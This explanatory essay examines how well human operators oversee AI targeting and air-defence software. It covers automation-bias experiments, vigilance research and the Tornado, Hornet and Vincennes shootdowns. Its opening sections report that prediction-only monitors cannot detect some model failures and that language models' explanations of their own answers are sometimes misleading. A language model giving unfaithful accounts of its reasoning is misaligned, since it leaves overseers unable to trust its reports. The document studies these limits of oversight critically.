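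The preprint *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) states that a system that has left the conditions in which it is competent "does not announce the fact". The paper offers a proof that no monitor using only a model's predictions can detect one class of failures better than chance. Detecting those failures requires examining the model's internal structure, which a reviewer at her screen has no way to do.

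Older air-defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's combat system, run largely on rules that programmers wrote, so engineers can trace why a given input produced a given output. In a learned system, training sets the numbers that determine the output, and there may be no rule that a person could read. ARI treats this as a major break with the past. The difference is major for investigators, who can spend months on an accident, but it matters less to the operator during an engagement, because she has no time to trace a written rule either.

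Researchers have tried to make learned systems easier to understand by generating explanations. One common method fits a simpler model to the complicated one and uses it to show which features mattered most. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that no single simplified explanation can stay faithful in all conditions. The simpler model has to be wrong about some cases, and nobody notices the errors as long as those cases are rare. Suppose an explanation correctly describes how the software recognises every truck except those under nets. If 2 per cent of the trucks in training were under nets, the explanation looks excellent, but in a war where 40 per cent are under nets, it is wrong about 40 per cent of the trucks.

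*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) measured such a decline in a small neural network. As the researchers moved the data away from the training conditions, a fixed explanation method became steadily less faithful to what the network was doing. Their method, which adapts to the new data, stayed accurate throughout. The problem may therefore be partly fixable, although results from a small network in a controlled test may not hold for a targeting system.

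Language models can explain their answers in ordinary English, but the explanations are not necessarily true. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), these explanations often misrepresent the process that produced the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of itself do help to predict its behaviour, but about 7 per cent of those from leading models, and about 15 per cent from two very small ones, were so misleading that all five models using them to predict behaviour got it wrong. A developer can tolerate a rate of 7 per cent because she can run more tests, but the reviewer has only one explanation for one target and cannot tell whether it is one of the misleading ones.

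Palod and colleagues also tested how explanations affect people. Participants who read an argument for the machine's answer accepted 74 per cent of the right answers, up from 60 per cent without it, and 58 per cent of the wrong ones, up from 54 per cent. With 25 people in each group, the small rise for wrong answers could easily be chance, so the experiment does not establish that explanations made people more likely to accept them. But there is no sign that the argument helped people catch errors. In 83 per cent of cases, participants said it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written it after the answer was produced.

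### Watching a machine that is usually right

An operator on the loop also has to notice that something has gone wrong. People find this difficult after a machine has taken over the work, and psychologists call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*, even though these people are still formally in charge. They have lost track of what the machine is doing, so they notice a failure late and do not know how to respond.

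The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about the control rooms of industrial plants. She observed that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then gives the operator the "impossible task" of making sure that it does the job properly. If the computer works faster and takes more factors into account, the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. And if the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

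Her argument applies well to an air-defence computer that weighs the speed, height and course of dozens of objects at once, but less well to a tank detector, whose advantage over people is that it can search thousands of images. When the software flags an object as a tank, a person who could never have searched all those images may still see that it is a tractor. According to Pentagon figures from 2024, analysts were better than Maven at recognising objects. For these tasks, a reviewer can check the output if they have the time and the picture.

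Bainbridge also cited experiments from 1950 showing that, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Plant managers tried to keep operators alert by making them write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

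Later research broadly supports her. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a systematic review, reports that work that demands constant attention but little physical activity reliably makes people worse at detecting problems. Slides on a meta-analysis, published by the US National Academies, describe how people look less at the underlying process as automation increases. When the automation fails, they may not notice, or they may intervene wrongly or too late.

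An air-defence crew that waits for weeks between alarms is exposed to this. The desk officer who receives a nomination every 86 seconds is never idle, but she too can lose track of the wider situation if she sees only the entries that the software shows her.

Operators also need recent knowledge of the situation to take over. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no such preparation and must act on very little information. *Human control of AI systems* attributes the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the 2009 crash of an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris to this loss of awareness. In both, the operators could not work out what had failed or how to fix it.

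Skills also fade, because people learn to diagnose faults by doing the work and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Targeting staffs may face the same loss when analysts who learned to read imagery themselves retire and their successors have only checked the software's labels. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which least often need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

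Tiredness makes people at least slightly worse at judging their own work. In the sonar experiment by Smith and colleagues, participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and kept finding about four fifths of the targets with the software's help. But their confidence ratings became a poorer guide to whether they were right, scoring 0.70, down from 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The experiment does not show whether the software protected their detection rate from fatigue, because nobody did the task tired and without it. The drop in the confidence score still matters because navies use these ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object.

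In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, reviewed Bainbridge's warnings 40 years later. She found that they still apply and that AI adds new difficulties, including that people cannot easily see its limitations. Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously," but a classifier that mistakes a crane for a launcher does not fail obviously the way a radar does when it goes blank.

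### Why not treat the software like radar?

People reasonably rely on many instruments they cannot inspect. A pilot flying in cloud trusts her altimeter, and a doctor trusts a blood test from a laboratory he has never visited. Few air-defence operators could work out an aircraft's position from raw radar echoes. It may therefore seem unreasonable to expect reviewers to understand or recheck what targeting software does. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which discusses AI in military decision support, cites a general defence of this view by Fritz (2024), who argues that people should defer to such systems under certain conditions.

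The objection is right that opacity alone is no reason to reject a machine. But the pilot has good grounds for trusting her altimeter. Engineers have measured how far altimeters err at different heights and temperatures, so she knows what error to expect in the conditions she flies in. She can also check the reading against the known elevation of the runway before take-off.

Operators can have excellent grounds for believing the distance a radar reports. The radar measures it by timing an echo, and technicians can test the result repeatedly against an aircraft whose position they know. The same screen may also label an object as hostile, but the system infers this from the object's speed, height and course, so operators can have much weaker grounds for believing the label.

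Measuring the error rate of such labels takes many checked cases. If software gets 300 cases in a row right, its developers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 1 per cent, because a system with a 1 per cent error rate would do this only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The 300 cases have to come from the conditions of use, and somebody has to establish the truth about each of them without the software's help. After a change of season, terrain or enemy tactics, the developers may have to start again. Altimeters have less of this problem, since enemies do not manipulate air pressure to deceive them. Enemies do jam radar, but crude jamming often shows up on the screen as noise, so the operator at least knows that something is wrong.

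Feedback is harder still to get in war. Images taken after an attack in open country usually show whether the target was a tank, but images of a destroyed house don't show whether the man inside was a fighter. If the reviewer rejects the nomination and nobody attacks, she may never learn whether she was right. Without feedback, neither she nor the developers can correct their mistakes. Research on rare targets suggests how much feedback matters for people. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven remedies for missed targets. Only one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped observers find more of the rare ones, and it also caused more false alarms.

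The comparison with instruments is thus strongest for objects with a distinctive shape, in familiar surroundings, where somebody can inspect the result. It is weakest for judgements about who a person is or what he intends. Even where the comparison holds, it shows only that operators need not check every output, provided that others have tested the machine thoroughly beforehand and keep testing it as conditions change. A pilot, for example, does not verify each altimeter reading in flight, but she would not take off with an altimeter that nobody had tested at altitude. The comparison does not show that operators can check the output in time.

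## Do people trust a machine's target advice too much or too little?

How well a reviewer catches errors also depends on how readily she defers to the software when she disagrees with it. She adopts its mistakes if she defers too readily and rejects good advice if she defers too rarely. The same readiness to defer can be too much with one machine and too little with another.

Suppose a reviewer classifies 1,000 images and gets 800 right on her own. She then sees the software's answers and switches to them in half the cases where they differ from hers. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not she is, it contradicts 40 of her right answers and she gives up 20 of them. It also contradicts 190 of her 200 wrong answers, and she corrects 95. She ends with 875 right answers, more than she had alone but fewer than the 950 she would have had by always following the software,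 so she trusted it too little. If the software is right only half the time and she still switches in half the cases where they differ, she gives up 200 right answers and corrects 50 wrong ones. She ends with 650 right answers, fewer than if she had ignored the software.

In the three experiments closest to target identification, the machine's advice was no better than chance, although the participants did not know this. Experiments of this kind can show that people trust a machine too much, but they are a poorer test of whether people trust a good machine too little.

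### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

The largest of the three studies, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They practised on five clear images without a time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right.

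Participants then completed ten timed rounds, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft was hidden. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. They decided at random whether each recommendation was right, regardless of this description.

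Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With only two possible answers, advice that is right half of the time contradicts half of all first answers, however accurate the participants are. If participants rarely changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they changed nearly half of the answers that it contradicted.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as knowledge of it increases. People who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who know a little would be overconfident (psychologists call this the *Dunning-Kruger effect*), and people who know a lot would follow it about as often as they should. They scored each participant's background in AI from quiz questions, programming experience, use of AI applications and exposure to the subject. With other characteristics held constant, people with the lowest score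 changed their answers after 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent at the highest score.

The rise and fall fit the theory, but the rates don't show who relied on the AI correctly. The advice was right as often as it was wrong, so changing an answer was not in itself a mistake. Complete beginners changed their answers 20 per cent of the time, and the people with the strongest background 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn take the first rate as a sign of aversion and the second as a sign of balance, but on the rates alone one could equally call the experts averse. The survey also included few experts. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

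The accuracy figures support the theory better. Among participants who had done poorly during practice, accuracy with the algorithm's help rose with their background in AI, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. Knowing something about AI seems to have helped them tell when to accept a correction.

People who were better at the task relied less on the AI. Those who got every practice image wrong changed their answers after more than 25 per cent of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. A well-tested human analyst persuaded participants more often than a well-tested algorithm, but they preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still in training. Hearing that the algorithm had been tested extensively made little difference to people who distrusted AI in general. Armed forces that publish good test results may therefore mostly reassure operators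 who already trust AI.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public can fairly stand in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, because there is no reason to expect them to do the task differently. A later experiment with future officers casts doubt on this.

### West Point cadets compared with the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They recruited the cadets from an international relations course that everyone at the academy must take. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45 per cent completed the survey, in return for a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course points. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

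The researchers counted mistakes only for AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could find the right answer by comparing the picture with a guide. In the harder rounds, one of the three distinguishing features was completely hidden, so nobody could verify the advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent.

The researchers also give adjusted estimates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These are about twice the unadjusted figures, mainly because they leave out the rounds in which the AI was right, when there was no wrong advice to follow. They also allow for differences in age, sex, practice score, and background and trust in AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due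 to chance.

The 20 mistakes by cadets and 143 by the public therefore produce different rates depending on which rounds one counts. The first two rows of this table come from Kahn and colleagues. The others are rough calculations that assume the AI was wrong in half of the rounds and people were as accurate as in practice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
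| Wrong advice followed | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rounds in which the advice was wrong | about 258 | about 796 |
| Share of those in which people followed it | about 8% | about 18% |
| Rounds in which the advice was wrong and the first answer right | about 199 | about 414 |
| Share of those in which people followed it | about 10% | about 35% |

The last row is the most useful for judging how easily wrong advice leads people to abandon a right answer. That can happen only if their first answer was right, and cadets started with more right answers. On these figures, the public gave up a right answer about three and a half times as often as the cadets. The exact shares would change if people were less accurate under time pressure than in practice, as they may well have been.

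### Were the cadets less biased or just better at the task?

The cadets classified 77 per cent of the practice images correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public. Guessing every time would give about 50 per cent, so many members of the public could barely do the task even with clear images and no time limit. Some may have clicked through the survey without trying. A person who cannot tell the aircraft apart cannot use the picture to check the advice independently, and may follow wrong advice because she has no better idea of the answer.

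Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the cadets still did better. But a practice score based on five images is a crude measure of skill. Someone who would classify 70 per cent of such images correctly in the long run gets all five right about one time in six, and two or fewer right about as often. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only part of the difference in skill, and the rest can look like an effect of being a cadet.

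The groups differed in other ways. Kahn and colleagues surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had become widespread. They argue that the average person's knowledge of AI had not changed enough to matter, though they accept that some of the cadets' stronger background reflects greater exposure to AI since 2022. The cadets were American, while the public came from nine countries. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the public, and 59 per cent of the cadets had a scientific or technical education, compared with 36 per cent of the public. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may well have helped them, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of that teaching from the effects of these other differences, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not established the cause.

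Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it had not, while the public's two rates were almost identical. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and the cadets did respond sensibly to the information they had. But the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. If a manufacturer or headquarters exaggerates how thoroughly it has tested a system, people who pay attention to such claims will be easier to mislead.

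The paper gives two different sets of overall rates for changed answers and doesn't explain the difference. The summary tables give 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for the cadets, but the text gives 11.6 and 6.5 per cent. In both sets, the cadets changed their answers less often than the public.

### The doubtful figures for algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. They put algorithm aversion at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, and conclude that the cadets' training did not make them more willing to accept good advice. If this is right, armed forces should worry at least as much about too little trust as about too much.

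The figures probably include many rounds in which the AI did not contradict the participant's first answer, so there was no contrary advice to reject. The researchers write that they excluded such rounds, but their counts suggest otherwise. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of those rounds should have included it. The researchers counted 516. For the public, the same calculation gives 1,560 rounds, and they counted 1,592. They therefore seem to have counted nearly every easier round with AI advice, although the AI should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of them.

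The researchers defined following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who correctly identified an aircraft and kept her answer when the AI agreed appears to count as averse, even though she rejected no advice. If the AI was right in 258 of the cadets' rounds and the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time, correct advice contradicted them in only about 59 rounds. About 199 of the 229 reported rejections would then be cases of agreement, leaving some 30 real rejections, or about half of the 59.

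That estimate is fragile. If the cadets were right in only 65 per cent of the timed rounds, they rejected about two thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them. The calculation gives a rejection rate of about 80 per cent for the public, which would mean they followed correct advice less often than incorrect advice. That is hard to believe, so an uneven split of correct and incorrect advice or some other problem in the counts may be distorting the result. The reported rates of aversion deserve little weight until the researchers show how often the AI agreed with participants' first answers.

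Even when people do reject an algorithm's advice, they may not be averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether a participant who kept her answer distrusted the AI or was confident in herself. Their comparison with human advisers suggests that confidence played a large part, since cadets seem to have been reluctant to take advice from either source. They changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of rounds with an algorithm and 6.1 per cent with a human analyst, a difference that could easily be chance.

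### Following a robot's advice on whether to kill

People defer to a machine much more often when they cannot check the answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight grey images, each for about two thirds of a second and each with a symbol marking it as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it was. They then heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times and never learned whether they had been right.

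The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, and it agreed or disagreed with their identifications at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment, which had 135 participants, and 67 per cent of the time in the second, which had 423 participants online. They almost never changed an answer when it agreed.

Participants in the first experiment initially identified 72 per cent of the targets correctly, so the robot's objections were right only about 28 per cent of the time. After it disagreed, their accuracy fell to 54 per cent. In the second experiment, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their decisions about whether to fire 62 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second.

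Participants were selective about when they deferred to the robot. In both experiments, those who kept their first answer after the robot disagreed had been about 17 points more confident in it, on a 100-point scale, than those who changed it. Participants were also less likely to change a correct answer than an incorrect one, and less likely to switch from "civilians" to "enemies" than from "enemies" to "civilians". The researchers see the reluctance to reclassify civilians as a sign that people took the simulated killing seriously.

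The robot's appearance had little effect. People reversed 68 per cent of their identifications when a humanoid robot disagreed and 65 per cent when the advice came in a text box from a plain machine that did not react to their choices. Their belief that the machine was good at the task seems to have mattered more. In the second experiment they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. These results are relevant to military software, which is more likely to show its advice as a label on a map than to speak through a robot.

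Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task, which they designed to make people uncertain, bears no resemblance to real procedures for detecting threats. The design worked: when the image reappeared, participants had only a weak memory to weigh against the robot's advice. Most people in that position would defer to a confident colleague, and deferring to the robot would have been wise if it had been right 90 per cent of the time. Participants trusted it too much because they assumed it was competent without evidence. An operator who has only a symbol on a screen and a few seconds to judge it is arguably closer to these participants than to a West Point cadet with a clear picture and a guide.

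### Advice without a right answer

Commanders also have to make decisions that no test of accuracy can settle, such as how much risk their soldiers should bear to spare civilians. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied whether a machine can influence these decisions too. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked on command exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence and validated targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

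At the end, each cadet chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical war. Sacrificing all the civilians led to the fewest deaths overall, about 4 million instead of 6 million. The assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The share who changed was almost the same after the robot's advice (49 per cent) as after the human's (48 per cent).

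The assistant next gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their minds, 28 did so again, and 16 returned to their original answer. There was no comparison group without advice, so some may have changed only because they had to answer the same question three times. With so few cadets, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between the robot and the human. But the result gives no reason to think officers will set aside a machine's advice because the question is moral.

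### Time pressure and reliable machines

There is only modest direct evidence from military tasks that people rely on machines more when they are in a hurry, as many writers assume. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, 2009), participants matched missiles with missions under time limits that tightened towards the end. Under pressure, they used the automation significantly more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. The increase in use does not show that they checked the automation's output less carefully.

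Mary Cummings raised the issue of automation bias in time-critical decisions in a 2004 paper. Related tests of a simple decision aid for redirecting the US Navy's Tomahawk missiles pointed to the same danger and showed that more automation did not necessarily make controllers perform better.

The aircraft experiments cannot isolate the effect of time pressure. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both a tighter time limit and a more obscured aircraft. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their count of mistakes. Their encouraging result therefore applies to people who had enough information to check the advice, and it may not hold for operators who lack that information.

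Research in medicine is also mixed. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites work that found stronger automation bias under time pressure and in ambiguous or rare cases. But in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions, neither interruptions nor harder tasks increased the number of automation bias errors. Time pressure may matter most when it stops people from checking output they could otherwise have checked.

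The prescribing experiment also tested an error that the aircraft experiments could not. Participants missed dangerous prescriptions when the software raised no alert, just as an air-defence crew might overlook a missile that its system failed to flag. They also acted on false alerts. But correct alerts sharply reduced prescribing errors, so people can be biased by a machine and still do much better with its help.

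A machine's good record can make people less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has checked a hundred correct answers has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy itself increases bias, but the comparison as they quote it does not quite show that. People may have stayed alert because the accuracy varied, rather than because it was lower on average. If so, a system that is always mediocre would make its operators less careful too, and they would have more errors to miss.

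### Attitudes, expertise and reliance

Armed forces often ask their members whether they trust AI, which is easier than observing how they use it. Paul Lushenko used a more refined version of this method in a 2025 *conjoint experiment*, which asked members of the US military to judge hypothetical systems whose features varied at random, to estimate how much each feature affected their trust. According to Kahn and colleagues, his work, including an earlier study of cadets that he conducted with Robert Sparrow, shows that military respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how it should be used and overseen.

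The West Point cadets expressed similar views. They were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and see benefits in it, but they were also more worried about its dangers and less inclined to believe it is more accurate than people. Among the public, those who thought AI more accurate outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets, those who disagreed led by 7. Yet in the adjusted analysis of mistakes, a person's attitude to AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice.

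People may also misjudge how they would act. In one flight simulation, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine did so, although they said in an interview that they would only have reduced its power to idle. An officer who says she would never approve a strike based only on an algorithm's recommendation may do so when the list of targets is long and the entry looks ordinary.

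The pilots also show that expertise does not reliably protect people from following bad advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians followed a leading language model's diagnostic reasoning even when it was wrong. The US Navy personnel in the sonar experiment had formal training and ample time but still accepted more than a fifth of the software's false marks. That is well above the cadets' rate, but the cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice, while the sonar software marked the targets before the operators had judged them.

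Targeting software usually works more like the sonar. An analyst sees a box labeled "tank" around the vehicle before she has formed an opinion. Participants in the aircraft experiments had to answer before seeing the machine's advice, which probably made them less dependent on it, so those experiments may understate how often analysts follow a wrong label.

### Conditions the experiments left out

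The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete their survey, and participants in the drone simulation made 12 decisions each. A reviewer who handles a nomination every 86 seconds makes more than 300 decisions in an eight-hour shift and does the same the next day. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists conditions in which people are least likely to catch a machine's errors, including the end of a shift, juggling several tasks, and using a system that has generally been reliable. Targeting staffs may face all three at once. The sonar experiment tested tired operators, but not over weeks of such shifts.

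Months of use may also change how people judge on their own. In an experiment reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had done a classification task with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took the AI away. They also carried the bias over to ambiguous cases. If the same happens to analysts, their judgement will not immediately become independent again when a commander switches off faulty software.

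None of the three experiments closest to target identification made errors rare, because doing so would require far more participants. The adjusted West Point comparison rests on 870 rounds with wrong advice. If the AI were wrong 1 per cent of the time, collecting that many would take 87,000 rounds, or 8,700 participants with ten rounds each. But a system that is wrong half of the time would never pass a serious test, and operators would soon notice that it was useless. Commanders need to know how people respond when a wrong recommendation follows a hundred correct ones.

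The participants also risked very little. Higher stakes might make them more careful, and Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as a decision becomes more important. In air defence, however, caution can also mean trusting the machine. An operator who wrongly doubts an alarm may be killed, so fear could make her fire on an identification that she would have questioned in a laboratory. An analyst who reviews a strike on a distant house is in no such danger, and her mistake would mainly harm the people inside.

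Finally, participants in the aircraft and drone experiments had no superior to answer to, whereas an officer who rejects a nomination may have to explain the delay to a commander who wants 1,000 decisions an hour. Kahn and colleagues warn that military procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer might then follow bad advice without being biased herself. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

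## What do air-defence accidents show about trusting fast automation?

Crews at war face the danger and the pressure from superiors that the experiments left out. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft after mistaking them for missiles. In the Persian Gulf in 1988, the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner even though the ship's computers were tracking it accurately.

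### The Tornado over Kuwait

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence published the British board of inquiry's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

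The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radar signals) coming straight at them. The battery sent the aircraft an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a code, but got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

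The software had worked as its programmers intended. They had written criteria broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met those criteria. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because it lost power, and the aircraft's crew did not know. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder sends no reply, and the Patriot software treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The missing reply must have looked like confirmation to the Patriot crew, but it was not an independent check because the software had already used it.

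The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder. The crew also lacked a full picture of the air traffic. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, but the crew launched the missile themselves.

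The crew could also have waited. The board found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A minute is much longer than the 11 seconds in the warship example, but a crew who believe a missile is coming at them risk their lives by waiting that long. The Army had also trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms.

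US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder, the software's criteria, the crew's training and flight routes that took no account of the Patriots' positions. The crew relied on a wrong output, but they had almost no information that contradicted it, so their mistake fits the definition of automation bias poorly. The Army had also taught them to act as they did.

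### The Hornet near Karbala

Ten days later, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, near Karbala in Iraq. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken his jet for an incoming Iraqi missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other, apparently the Hornet, as a ballistic missile.

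The military has disclosed much less about this case. The board's public summary does not explain why a jet looked like a ballistic missile, how long the crews had or whether the battery was in automatic mode. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten news report, says soldiers also broke launch procedures, but that the released findings gave no details. The public therefore cannot tell what the crews could have checked.

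If the two batteries and the command centre shared tracks, or their software made the same mistake, their agreement was hardly stronger evidence than a report from one of them.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's "largely automatic" operating procedure a poor match for this war. The Army had also trained operators to trust the software. Both would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot units engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The units were assigned to engage only ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles, not aircraft.

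The board estimated that the 60 Patriot units in the field had millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. If there were two million, and the two shootdowns were the only serious errors, the error rate would be only one in a million. But the two aircraft made up 2 of 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. The Army's air-defence centre found that rate unacceptable, and its commanding general requested a separate study of the human side.

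Unreliable transponders made false alarms more likely. The board found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. If 1 per cent of the 41,000 sorties had flown with a silent transponder, 410 flights would not have sent the reply that could identify them as friendly.

Patriot's main task was to stop ballistic missiles, and it engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. The board judged that eight of the interceptions succeeded and that the ninth probably did. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The crews' readiness to trust the system may therefore have prevented more deaths than it caused, although nobody can know where every missile would have landed.

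The board recommended giving operators more control over the system's main actions, with new software, displays and training. It also recommended better links between air-defence systems. An operator with more control who still sees only the symbol would have little reason to decide differently.

### What Aegis recorded on the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

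Aegis detected the airliner 47 nautical miles (87 kilometres) away, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The system received only one IFF code from it, 6760 in Mode III. Airliners use this mode, but military aircraft can use it too. The sailor responsible for identification saw a different code, 1100 in Mode II, which intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters.

The sailor was using a separate indicator that did not automatically follow the aircraft he had selected. For almost 90 seconds, he left it set to receive signals from near the airport while the airliner flew on. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day carried signals unusually far. The sailor announced a possible F-14, and another crew member added that label to the ship's large screens. One officer called out that the aircraft might be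 a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him.

At about 15 miles, a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending, although his console should have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats also had a console, but he passed the report on without checking it. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

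| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the Aegis data (feet) | What the crew did, reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 6,160 | The crew report an F-14 |
| 29 | 7,000 | The ship warns the aircraft to turn away |
| 20 | about 10,000 | Rogers holds his fire |
| 12 | 12,370 | One sailor recalls hearing that the aircraft had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 | 12,950 | The ship fires; three crew members recall altitudes between 6,000 and 8,000 feet |
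| 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

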